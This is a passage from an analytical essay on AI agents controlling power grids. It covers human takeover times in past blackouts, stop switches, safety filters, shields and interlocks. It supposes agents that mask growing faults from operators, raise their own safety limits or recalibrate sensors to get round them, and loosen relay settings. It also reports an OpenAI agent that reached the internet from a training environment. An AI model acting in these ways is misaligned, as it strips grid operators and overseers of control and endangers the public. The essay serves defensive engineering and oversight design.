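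Records on access would be easier to collect. For each agent, a company could list the commands it can send without approval, the largest share of the system that one command can reach, and whether the agent ever inherits permissions from the person using it. The company could also count the changes the agent proposed, the changes people rejected, and the changes that went ahead without review. Kiro was supposed to need two people's approval, and Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times shows why an agent's actual permissions matter more than its intended ones.

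## Whether human operators could step in in time

If a bad action gets past every approval step, staff can still limit the damage if they act soon enough. They have to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it. If these steps take *N*, *W*, *D* and *A* minutes, and the system passes the point of no return *T* minutes after the trouble starts, people can prevent the collapse only if

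*N* + *W* + *D* + *A* < *T*

In the North American blackout of 2003, operators had about an hour to step in. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, about a minute and a half passed between the first power plants disconnecting and the whole grid going dark. Neither blackout involved an AI agent, but both give a realistic idea of how long people have to respond.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

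Shortly after 14:14, the software that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. No alarm had been set up for this kind of failure, so the screens showed no warning. The server that ran the software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered pages to the computer support staff. They had restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

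Meanwhile, high-voltage lines were touching trees that the company had let grow too tall.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring company calls about it at 14:32, but staff see no sign of a fault |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails, and the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule | Nobody notices |
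| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | Power stations and other control centres soon call about strange readings |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | At 15:42 an operator tells computer support that "we've got something seriously sick" |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing around Akron | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects | Staff have not cut off any customers |

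The task force concluded that operators could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of what FirstEnergy was supplying, before 16:05:57. According to its simulations, cutting off 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, so operators would have had to cut off more demand the longer they waited.

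The operators took about 37 of the 60 minutes after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed to notice that something was wrong. The silent alarms don't explain why they didn't use the more than 20 minutes that remained. They struggled to diagnose the problem, and as late as 15:56 they believed it was mainly on a neighbour's grid. FirstEnergy also rated the Sammis–Star line for 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while its neighbours used an emergency limit of 1,076, so the same reading could look safe in one control room and dangerous in another. The company never declared an emergency. Even if it had, it could have switched off few customers remotely, and its plan for wider cuts required sending people out to operate switches. Its operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training.

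MISO, the organisation that oversaw the region's grid, could have warned the operators. It had software that tested what would happen if another line failed. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix a data error, forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. More bad data then kept the software from working properly until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

After 16:05:57, the cascade spread much faster than operators could act. Within seven minutes, it had blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario and shut down 508 generating units. The north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid in nine seconds. Some relays meant as back-up protection against distant short circuits disconnected lines in response to heavy loads, which left operators even less time. The task force writes that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started".

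### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout cut off all 25,638 megawatts of demand in mainland Spain and all 5,900 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's final report of March 2026, which attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control and generators that disconnected.

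The slow phase lasted about half an hour. At about 12:03 and 12:19, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Unlike FirstEnergy's staff, the Spanish and French operators noticed and responded quickly. They reduced Spain's exports to France and connected more lines inside Spain, which damped the swings but also raised the voltage on the Spanish grid.

The first generators disconnected at 12:32. Voltage then rose quickly and more generators disconnected, including some that had been helping to hold the voltage down. By 12:33 both countries had lost power. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in continental Europe.

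So operators can have time to act and still fail if their remedy for the visible problem makes a less visible one worse. An agent might have chosen differently if it had simulated how each remedy would affect voltage, but if told only to stop the oscillations, it could have made the same choice as the operators.

Only automatic devices can act in the fast phase, but the Iberian case shows that they also have to suit the failure. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers, operated in Spain and Portugal. But it responds mainly to falling frequency, and it tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high.

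### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In both blackouts, people were already running the grid when the trouble started. If agents ran it, staff would first have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial automation.

A company automates a job because a machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check the machine's work. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. They also lose skills they don't practise, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the job takes the most skill. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because staff so rarely have to step in.

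Taking over also requires a mental picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over from an agent in an emergency gets no such preparation.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Operators of a grid that covers several states would probably need much longer, because they can't see the grid the way a driver sees the road. The wide range in the drivers' times also matters, because a safe handover has to allow for the slowest person on the shift.

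Some skills seem to fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Control-room work consists mostly of such mental tasks.

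Some evidence also suggests that using AI in particular can weaken people's skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop. But it covered only the first few months of AI use, which suggests that skill can fade quickly.

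FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms, but too many can be just as bad. In 1994, two operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to diagnose a fault. An agent could help a great deal by grouping alarms that share a cause, though staff would then depend on it to group them correctly.

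None of this research tested control-room staff who supervise AI agents. It supports the claim that *N* and *W* would be longer for people who had been watching an agent than for people who had been running the grid themselves, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Whether agents would hide the slow phase or extend it

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting its symptoms until the failure is beyond control. This may be the most serious problem for people supervising agents on a grid.

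Suppose a growing fault makes a grid need extra voltage support, starting at 1 unit and doubling every ten minutes. Staff get an alarm when the shortfall reaches 10 units, and the grid collapses when it reaches 40. An agent can supply up to 60 units.

| | Alarm after | Collapse after | Time left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 33 minutes | 53 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Agent, with an alarm for unmet need only | 61 minutes | 66 minutes | 5 minutes |
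| Agent, with an alarm when it is supplying 10 units | 33 minutes | 66 minutes | 33 minutes |

The agent delays the collapse by 13 minutes. But if the alarm measures only the voltage that customers receive, staff lose three-quarters of their warning time. If it also measures how much of its reserves the agent has used, they have more time than they would without an agent. The company should therefore monitor those reserves even when all other readings look normal.

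FirstEnergy's operators had a clue of this kind. Shortly before 13:30, one of them told a power station that voltages were "sagging all over the system" and asked for help. If an agent had made that request automatically, the operators might not have known that the grid needed unusual support. However, the clue helped them little because they treated the low voltages as fairly normal for a hot day.

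Agents could also shorten the slow phase. Ohio's grid lasted for an hour after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed because the remaining lines had enough spare capacity to carry its power for a while. If an agent had already used that capacity to save money, the same tree might have started the cascade at 15:05. An agent that reacts within seconds could also take several harmful steps before anyone has read the first alarm.

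The optimists have a good reply, because much of what failed in Ohio was work that software does well. According to the task force, FirstEnergy's program for testing the loss of further lines was probably running that afternoon, but nobody looked at the results. An agent that read them every few minutes might have warned the operators soon after 15:05. It could also have pieced together the information from phone calls, which reached different people in a control room where staff rarely shared what they had heard.

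But the agent would have needed correct data. MISO's program failed partly because it treated a line that was out of service as still working, and investigators could not establish whether FirstEnergy's program was receiving accurate updates. An agent using the same stale data could have reported that the grid was secure. To gain the hour, it would have needed an independent way to detect outdated data, such as comparing its readings with a neighbour's.

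### A stop order that takes 35 seconds

If staff suspect the agent itself, they might want to switch it off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, outlines how the company contains and monitors its models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks models in the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

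That is fast enough for some past failures but not for others.

| Event | Time available | Left for noticing, diagnosing and deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003: from the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line to the last chance to avert the cascade | 60 minutes | More than 59 minutes |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025: from the first disconnections to the blackout | About 90 seconds | About 55 seconds |
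| Virginia, 2024: from the first voltage dip to the loss of most of the data centres' demand | 16 seconds | None |
| North-eastern grid, 2003: from the wave of line failures to separation | 9 seconds | None |

Even in Ohio, 35 seconds would have been a tiny part of the delay. OpenAI's figure counts time only after someone has decided to intervene, so it covers *A* but not *N*, *W* or *D*, which can take much longer. In September 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had reached the internet from a training environment. If the stop itself had taken only 35 seconds, other things would still have taken up more than 99% of the 2.5 hours.

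OpenAI built Control Room for its research workloads, not for an agent that a grid company has connected to its substations. A grid company would need its own switch, preferably installed at the equipment, so that it could block the agent's commands even if the connection to the agent's provider is down. Blocking commands could take less than a second, but it would not close a breaker that the agent had already opened or reconnect power plants that had shut down in response.

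### When it is dangerous to stop a controller

A chatbot that stops typing does no harm. If a controller stops, the equipment keeps running and nobody is adjusting it. How long this is safe depends on how quickly conditions drift:

time before trouble = room left before a limit ÷ speed of drift

With invented but plausible numbers, the results differ enormously:

| The agent controls | Room left | Drift once it stops | Time before trouble |
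|---|---|---|---|
| A cold store | 6°C | 1°C an hour | 6 hours |
| A region's power balance as demand rises | 300 MW | 20 MW a minute | 15 minutes |
| A reactor vessel that heats itself | 10°C | 5°C a minute | 2 minutes |

Staff at the cold store would not have to take over immediately. Operators managing the power balance would have about as long as the operators Bainbridge described took to get a feel for a process. Nobody could safely take over the reactor vessel unprepared, so another automatic controller or an emergency shutdown would have to act first.

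FirstEnergy faced a similar choice in 2003. After the control room learned that its alarms had failed, computer staff discussed restarting the whole control system, which was the only way to fix them. The operators refused because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information and control during the restart. Their fear was reasonable, and operators might feel the same about switching off an agent during an emergency.

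The server failures that afternoon also disabled FirstEnergy's automatic generation control twice, for 14 and 13 minutes, and the task force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. A back-up controller covered part of the first gap, and governors at the power stations don't depend on automatic generation control. So a company can stop a slow controller fairly safely if faster ones keep working.

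Stopping many agents at once is riskier. If one order switches off the agents at 500 battery sites, and each battery shuts off when its agent stops responding, the grid suddenly loses all that power, as it would if a large power station failed. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. That makes sense for research, but on a grid, a fault in such a system could shut down every agent at once.

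A safe handover therefore takes more than a switch:

1. A simpler controller runs alongside the agent and follows its current settings, so that it can take over without a jolt. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer.
2. Engineers decide in advance what happens if the agent stops halfway through a task. If it has opened one line and not yet closed the replacement, the simpler controller has to know whether to finish the job or reverse it.
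3. Staff receive a short list of what the agent has changed, which limits are close and what it was about to do. The list should come from an independent record of its commands, because a faulty agent may describe its own work wrongly.
4. One named person accepts control, and everyone else in the room knows who it is.
5. If many sites are involved, they hand over in small groups, unless the agents are doing damage faster than that.

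FirstEnergy would have struggled with the list and with telling everyone in the room. Its operators kept separate handwritten logs and had no systematic briefing when shifts changed, and the operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the ones who watched the lines. A company could correct these ordinary weaknesses before it installed an agent.

### Drills and records that would help

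Most of this disagreement is about times that companies could measure. A grid company could replay the afternoon of 14 August 2003 on a training simulator, with some crews running the grid themselves and others supervising an agent. The alarms would fail silently for both groups. Instructors would record when each crew noticed the problem, correctly diagnosed it, decided what to do and acted, and whether it acted before the point of no return. They would also need to run ordinary shifts in which nothing goes wrong, or crews would expect trouble and notice it too quickly.

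As with tests of agents, one successful drill would show very little, but success in all 59 of 59 independent drills would give 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. The drills should also cover fast events like the one in Spain, where the right result is that automatic devices act and the crew doesn't make things worse.

Simulators can't show how much attention people pay after two years of watching an agent that is nearly always right. To measure that, the company could switch the agent off without warning on a quiet night, with the simpler controller ready, and time how long the staff take to gain full control. Repeating this every few months would show whether their skills were fading and give them some of the practice Bainbridge thought they needed.

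The rest of the evidence could come from real disturbances. Investigators already reconstruct large blackouts to the second, but small disturbances are far more common and usually get less attention. For each one, a company could record when the first sign appeared in the data, when staff recognised it, when they acted and how close the grid came to a limit. If the time between the first sign and recognition grew after the company began using agents, the agents would probably be masking the slow early phase of disturbances. If that time shrank without the grid running closer to its limits, that would be evidence from live control rooms that agents give people more time to act.

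## Whether hard limits around an agent can prevent a cascade

When a cascade takes seconds, only automatic devices can stop it. Engineers have several ways to limit a controller they don't trust, and these work even if nobody understands how the controller makes its decisions. Such limits are good at keeping an agent from damaging the equipment it runs, but stopping a cascade is harder because it can spread while every agent stays within its own limits.

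### A simple controller behind a complex one

In his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", Lui Sha described the Simplex design, which pairs a complex, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's research group, explains that the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

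Sha illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can't verify a fast sorting program but have proved that a slow one is correct. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not change any item, then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one does the job, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

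Engineers often can't tell whether a command to a physical system is correct, so Simplex checks something weaker:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the plane in conditions that the secondary controller can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground. Its backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the jet level and pulls it up.

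The untrusted controller must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch, so *S3A* (2012) puts both on a separate chip. The simple controller must also be able to return the system to safety from every state the switch allows, which is hard to achieve for a power grid. A jet can pull up and a chemical reactor can shut down, but no single manoeuvre makes a grid safe from every starting point.

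### A limit that tightens near the edge

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. A control barrier function lets engineers adjust an agent's commands gradually. It is a formula, *h*(*x*), that is zero or positive whenever the state *x* is safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard introduction, shows how a filter can use it to change commands as little as possible. In the simple form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, the filter picks the command closest to the agent's that satisfies

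d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink.

Suppose an agent controls the flow into a water tank with an area of 10 m². The water must stay below 10 metres, so *h* is 10 minus the level. The level is now 9.5 metres, 2 m³ flows out each minute, and α is 0.1 per minute. The margin *h* is therefore 0.5 metres and may shrink by at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 metres a minute. Over 10 m², that is 0.5 m³ a minute more than the outflow, so the inflow may not exceed 2.5 m³ a minute. The filter would reduce a command of 4 m³ a minute to 2.5 and leave a command of 2.2 unchanged.

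| Water level | Margin *h* | Highest inflow allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m | 7 m³ a minute |
| 9 m | 1 m | 3 m³ a minute |
| 9.5 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 m³ a minute |
| 9.9 m | 0.1 m | 2.1 m³ a minute |
| 10 m | 0 | 2 m³ a minute |

Even if the agent always asks for the maximum, the level approaches 10 metres without passing it. A smaller α would make the limit stricter, but the tank would fill slowly even when half empty.

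This guarantee holds only if the sensor and the model are accurate. If either is wrong, the tank can overflow even though the filter calculates correctly. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too low, the water can rise to 10.3 metres. If debris in the outlet cuts the outflow to 1.5 m³ a minute and the filter still uses 2 in its calculation, the water can rise to 10.5 metres.

A filter can also keep a system safe but stop it from doing its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that adding one can destroy a good controller's stability and leave the system stuck in an unwanted state. For example, a warehouse robot might stop in front of an obstacle and stay there, within all its limits but with its orders unfilled.

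### Shielding

Many agents choose from a list of separate actions, such as which line to open, instead of adjusting a flow. Researchers use shielding for these agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds of shield. One removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses, and the other replaces the agent's choice only if it is unsafe. A shield can work during training and afterwards.

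The shield needs a model that predicts what each action could lead to. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to calculate the risk of each action, then blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 1%. On a strained grid, the risk of an eventual overload might be 0.2% if the agent reconnects a line, 3% if it opens another line and 5% if it does nothing. The shield would then allow only the reconnection. Doing nothing is the riskiest choice here, so a shield that always defaulted to it would be dangerous.

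Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield of that kind on the small 14-substation grid. The shield simulates each action one step ahead, and if the action would overload a line, the shield replaces it with doing nothing. In 20 runs, Malik also forced a line out of service.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading | Actions rejected per run |
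|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | none |
| The same kind of policy with a shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped a lot, but lines still exceeded their limits. A shield can only reject harmful actions, and responding to an outage also requires finding a helpful one. The two-level policy found helpful actions, and the shield rarely had to intervene. On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, even without a shield, so that test was too easy to distinguish them. Malik also notes that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that develop later, and that the method covers only a single agent.

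### Safety instrumented systems

Chemical plants have for decades relied on a blunter limit, the safety instrumented system, which shuts equipment down when a reading passes a set point. It has its own sensors and logic unit, and usually its own valve or switch. IEC 61508 covers these systems in industry generally, and IEC 61511 covers them in process plants such as refineries. Both standards rate each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL).

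| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. IEC (2003), the standards body, accordingly has separate requirements in IEC 61511 for field devices, interfaces, testing and software. Suppose a sensor fails unnoticed once in 250 years on average, a logic unit once in 1,000 years and a valve once in 50 years. If staff test all of them once a year, a failed part stays undiscovered for six months on average. The chance that the function won't work when needed is therefore about

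½ × (1/250 + 1/1,000 + 1/50) = 0.0125

That is 1 in 80, which is only SIL 1, although the logic unit by itself would reach SIL 3. Testing the valve twice a year would lower the figure to 1 in 133, which is SIL 2, but each test may interrupt production.

The table's figures come from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, and are for systems that have to act at most once a year. If people run a vessel so that it needs the shutdown system once in ten years, a system built from the parts above would fail to prevent an accident about once in 800 years. If an agent runs the vessel closer to its limit and needs the system every month, the same system would fail about once in 45 years, because after a valve breaks, the next emergency will usually come before the next test. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* includes the likelihood of a dangerous event among the factors for choosing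 a level, so a company that installs an agent should redo this calculation.

### Google's cooling controller

Google's data centres are the best-documented case of an AI controller running inside limits like these at real sites. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The AI system, which runs in the cloud, receives readings from thousands of sensors.
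2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The system discards actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence, and checks the rest against limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the best remaining actions to the data centre.
5. The data centre's own control system checks them against a separate set of limits before carrying them out.

If the AI system breaks a limit, control moves smoothly to a neutral state, and ordinary rules can take over the cooling. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced energy savings, but they still rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

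The second check is valuable because the data centre can refuse a bad command even if the cloud system fails completely. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) adds another safeguard by testing each new controller on a digital twin before using it on the real equipment.

Gamble and Gao described their own system after only a few months of use, and they don't report how often the limits blocked an action. Mistakes in cooling are also easier to recover from than mistakes in a power grid, because a building warms up over minutes and each data centre can fall back on its own rules without affecting the others. One of Google's operators was amazed that the AI had learned to save energy by using winter weather to make unusually cold water. This shows that an agent can do things within its limits that the people who set them never thought of.

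### Flight tests

Most of the recent field tests of these methods have been on aircraft and satellites. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the untrusted controller was a human test pilot. Over five flights in September 2024, the pilot tried to make the X-62, a modified F-16, break its limits. The software kept calculating whether the jet could still turn away in time, and blended more of that turn into the pilot's commands as the margin shrank.

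The jet stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and out of the forbidden airspace in all 14 test scenarios. It exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the software sometimes stepped in earlier than it needed to. Singletary runs a company that develops such filters, but the paper reports these faults openly.

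The US Air Force flew AI agents on the X-62 jet in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* says a parallel programme tested new rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, but gives no results for those rules. The X-62 also has an older safety system that monitors over 200 limits, according to The Air Current, so the Air Force was not relying on the new rules alone.

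Two satellite tests are less informative about limits. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) let a neural network turn a small satellite in orbit, starting on 30 October 2025. A separate "Safety Cage" would have switched the network off if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees a second or broken other limits. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), the cage never had to intervene. Switching the network off would also have carried little risk, because this satellite collects enough solar power even while tumbling.

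In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) used another satellite to test a watchdog that predicts when a neural network is about to perform badly. In one run, the watchdog's forecast of the network's performance began to fall nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. They leave the performance of the limits themselves to a later paper.

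The F-16 test is the most useful of these because the pilot was trying to break the limits. A grid company could run a similar test in a simulator by replacing its agent with a program that always picks the most harmful command the limits allow. If the simulated grid collapses, the limits only work as long as the agent behaves well. However, none of these tests involved protecting a network, where keeping one component within its limits can push another past its own.

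### When every limit holds and the system still fails

A filter on each line would have allowed the agent's move in the four-line grid, because every line stayed within its limit, even though the move left the city one failure away from a blackout.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this. Two agents that can't cause a forbidden outcome alone may be able to cause it together, if the outcome requires something from both. For example, one agent can stop a cooling pump and another can close the valve to the back-up supply. Either action alone is harmless, but together they overheat the plant. The proof is simple, but it means that a company can't certify a group of agents by certifying each one.

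A company can still certify the group if it also sets rules for how the agents affect one another. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), each component has a contract listing its assumptions about the others and its guarantees to them. Engineers show that the whole system stays within its limits if every component meets its contract, and a trusted controller takes over from any component before it breaks its contract. In the plant, the second agent's contract could guarantee that the valve is open whenever the pump is off. But someone has to think of every such interaction, which Perrow argues people can't do.

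Agents may also be able to change their own limits. People need a way to adjust limits. Djebko and colleagues, for example, raised their satellite's wheel-speed limits by radio soon after the first tests. An agent with access to the same commands could do this in the course of ordinary work. If asked to reduce unnecessary shutdowns, it might find that one temperature limit caused most of them and raise it. Blocking access to the limit may not be enough, because the agent could get the same effect by recalibrating a sensor or editing the database of line ratings. A company would have to trace everything the limit depends on and make all of it read-only for the agent.

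Protective devices can also spread a cascade by working correctly, as relays did in 2003 and as Virginia's data centres did when they switched to backup power. Filters around agents could do the same if they disconnected every battery site at the same voltage. Setting slightly different voltage thresholds across the sites would stagger the disconnections, but some batteries would have to stay connected through deeper voltage dips.

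### Checking the whole grid before each action

The most direct remedy is a limit on the whole system, such as the N-1 test that the agent in the four-line grid did not run. The table shows how much power the agent could have moved from A to B under different limits.

| Limit | Most the agent can move from A to B |
|---|---|
| Line B must stay within its own limit | 33 MW |
| The grid must also survive the loss of C | 19 MW |
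| The grid must survive the loss of any one line | 7.5 MW |

Under the full check, line A would still have carried 76.5 megawatts instead of the 60 the agent achieved. The company would have had to relieve the line in a more expensive way, such as paying a power station to change its output.

The check also fails if agents run it separately. A second agent could safely move 5 megawatts from D to B if nothing else changed. If both agents check the same starting state and then act, B carries 54.5 megawatts, and its load would rise to 80 if A failed, 5 more than its limit. To prevent this, a coordinator has to approve one change at a time. If each check takes two seconds and 500 agents each request a change at once, the last one waits almost 17 minutes.

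Larger grids need far more simulations. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) takes its ten most promising actions, simulates each one with the failure of each line in turn, and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loading. On a grid with 186 lines, that is 1,860 simulations per decision, and testing every pair of failures would take about 172,000. The agent also drops the test when every option would leave some line overloaded after a failure. This is reasonable because it still has to act, but it means the agent works without the check when the grid is most strained.

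Most of these simulations assume that the power settles immediately after a line fails. *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017) shows that power and frequency can swing before they settle, and that these swings can trip more lines. Simulating the swings takes longer. The standard method of computing an exact safe region works for only about six continuous quantities, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), so it can't be used for a whole grid. Neural networks can approximate larger safe regions, but without a guarantee.

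Passing the N-1 test is also less reassuring when an agent aims for it. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) cites a suggestion that applying the N-1 rule while demand keeps growing pushes grids towards their critical level of loading. An agent trying to save money could keep the grid only just within the rule, so that it survives one failure but not two. The company would need to require and pay for a margin above the N-1 rule.

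### Rate limits and quotas

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can change things, which gives people and slower controllers time to notice a mistake. Like the filters, it needs to cover all the agents together. If each of 200 agents is allowed to change its output by 5 megawatts a minute, together they can move 1,000 megawatts in one minute. A shared limit of 300 megawatts a minute, split equally, would allow each agent 1.5 megawatts a minute.

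But if the grid suddenly lost a 900-megawatt import line, agents under that limit would need three minutes to replace the power, and the grid might have only seconds. Each site can measure the grid's frequency for itself, so the company could exempt changes that push the frequency back towards normal. It would then need to agree each agent's share of the response in advance, as grid operators already do for their areas.

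Agents don't seem good at sharing a limit on their own. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), AI agents competed for limited capacity. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, although the test conditions were not fully matched. The paper attributes the danger of overload to similarity between the agents and recommends that each agent make requests at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents.

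Having each agent decide at random whether to make a request is simple and needs no communication, but it is too weak for a power grid. If ten agents share capacity for five requests and each makes a request with 50% probability, they overload it in about 38% of rounds. Lowering the probability to 30% reduces overloads to about 5% of rounds, but on average two of the five places go unused. A central program that hands out five permits would prevent all overloads, but if it failed, no agent could act until someone restored it.

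### Interlocks that no software can alter

An overflow pipe at the 10-metre mark would protect the water tank from a bad sensor, a wrong model and an agent that edits its own limits, provided the pipe could carry the full inflow. The pipe would need somewhere to drain, and the company would lose some water. Similarly, a grid company can install relays whose settings change only when a technician turns a key at the substation.

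Hard limits are inflexible. A power line can carry more in cold weather. If a line is safe at 100 megawatts on the hottest day and 120 in winter, a fixed limit of 100 leaves a sixth of its winter capacity unused. Changing the settings by hand also takes work. If a crew needs half a day per substation, 1,000 substations take 500 crew-days.

Like an ordinary relay, a fixed interlock does not respond to conditions elsewhere on the grid. Interlocks are therefore better for blocking combinations of actions that are always wrong, such as connecting a line to the grid while it is earthed for repairs, than for setting how much power a line should carry in an emergency.

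### Splitting the grid into islands

If a cascade has already begun, operators or automatic devices can cut the grid into islands to keep the failure from spreading. The 2006 disturbance split Europe's grid into three unplanned islands. A planned split cuts the grid where little power flows, so that each island can nearly supply itself.

Suppose a region uses 6,000 megawatts and imports 400 of them from its neighbour. If it disconnects from the neighbour, it must immediately cut off customers using 400 megawatts, unless it has spare power stations running. If it stays connected, the cascade may black out the whole region. If the split works, disconnecting leaves fewer customers without power on average when the chance of a total blackout from staying connected is above 1 in 15. An automatic device would have to estimate that chance within seconds, and each false alarm would cut off some customers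 unnecessarily.

Permanent islands would avoid that decision but cost much more. Three connected areas can share 600 megawatts of reserves to cover the loss of their largest power station. If they separate and each still has a station that size, each needs its own 600 megawatts, for a total of 1,800. Frequency also changes faster on a small grid.

A cheaper option is to separate the agents and leave the power lines connected. Each area would have its own agents, with different underlying models, separate passwords and no common system that could send them all the same instruction. The company would have to pay several suppliers and give up some of the savings from coordinating the whole grid. An electrical failure could still spread between areas, but a bad update or a shared blind spot would be much less likely to affect every area at once.

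## Whether the damage would last

If every limit fails and a region loses power, the harm depends mostly on how long the power stays off. If equipment breaks, someone has to repair or replace it before service can return, which can take months. The failures of November 2026 interrupted service without breaking equipment. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists disruptions at US banks, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency, but mentions no broken equipment. An airline can resume flights soon after its computers work again.

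Most blackouts also end within days, partly because relays disconnect equipment before it breaks. These disconnections spread the cascade but leave most power stations able to restart. An agent told to avoid outages might find that the relays cause many of them, and so might loosen the relay settings. The grid could then have fewer blackouts but a much higher chance of a long one.

### How a command can wreck a machine

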